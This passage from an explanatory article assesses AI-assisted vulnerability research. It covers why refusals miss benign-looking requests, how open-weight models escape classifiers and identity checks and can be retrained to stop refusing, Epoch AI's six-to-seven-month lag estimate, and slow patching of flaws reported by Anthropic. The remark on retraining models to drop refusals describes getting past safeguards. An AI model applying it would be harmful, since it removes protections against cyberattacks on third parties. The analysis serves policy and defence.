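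Refusals would have trouble catching such research. A request to analyse a mathematical problem may contain no target, no malicious code and no mention of hacking, and cryptographers make similar requests to test whether a system is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Restricting access may delay misuse, but two companies reached such findings separately, so others may do the same.

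### Models that anyone can download

Refusals and identity checks work only while the attacker needs the company's model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where its developer can't enforce a classifier, close an account or check the user's identity. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that this protection lasts six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). If that gap held for every ability, a downloadable model would have matched Mythos Preview by about October or November 2026 and would match Astra by March or April 2027. The delay could be longer for the hardest exploits, because the estimate is an average over many tests. On SEC-bench Pro, for example, the open model GLM-5 did far worse than GPT-5.5.

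Attackers don't always need the best model. A CyberScoop reporter used two free models to find a flaw. One flaw is weak evidence that such models could break into a hardened browser, but many attacks are much easier than that. The exploit_agent program already ran some of its models on the attackers' own machines.

A lead of six or seven months is still valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. That is much longer than the typical organisation takes to fix a known exploited flaw, but finding flaws and writing patches also takes time. By 2 November, nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Many of those reports were recent, so the share should rise, but at that pace most of the flaws would still be unpatched when a comparable model became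 free to download.
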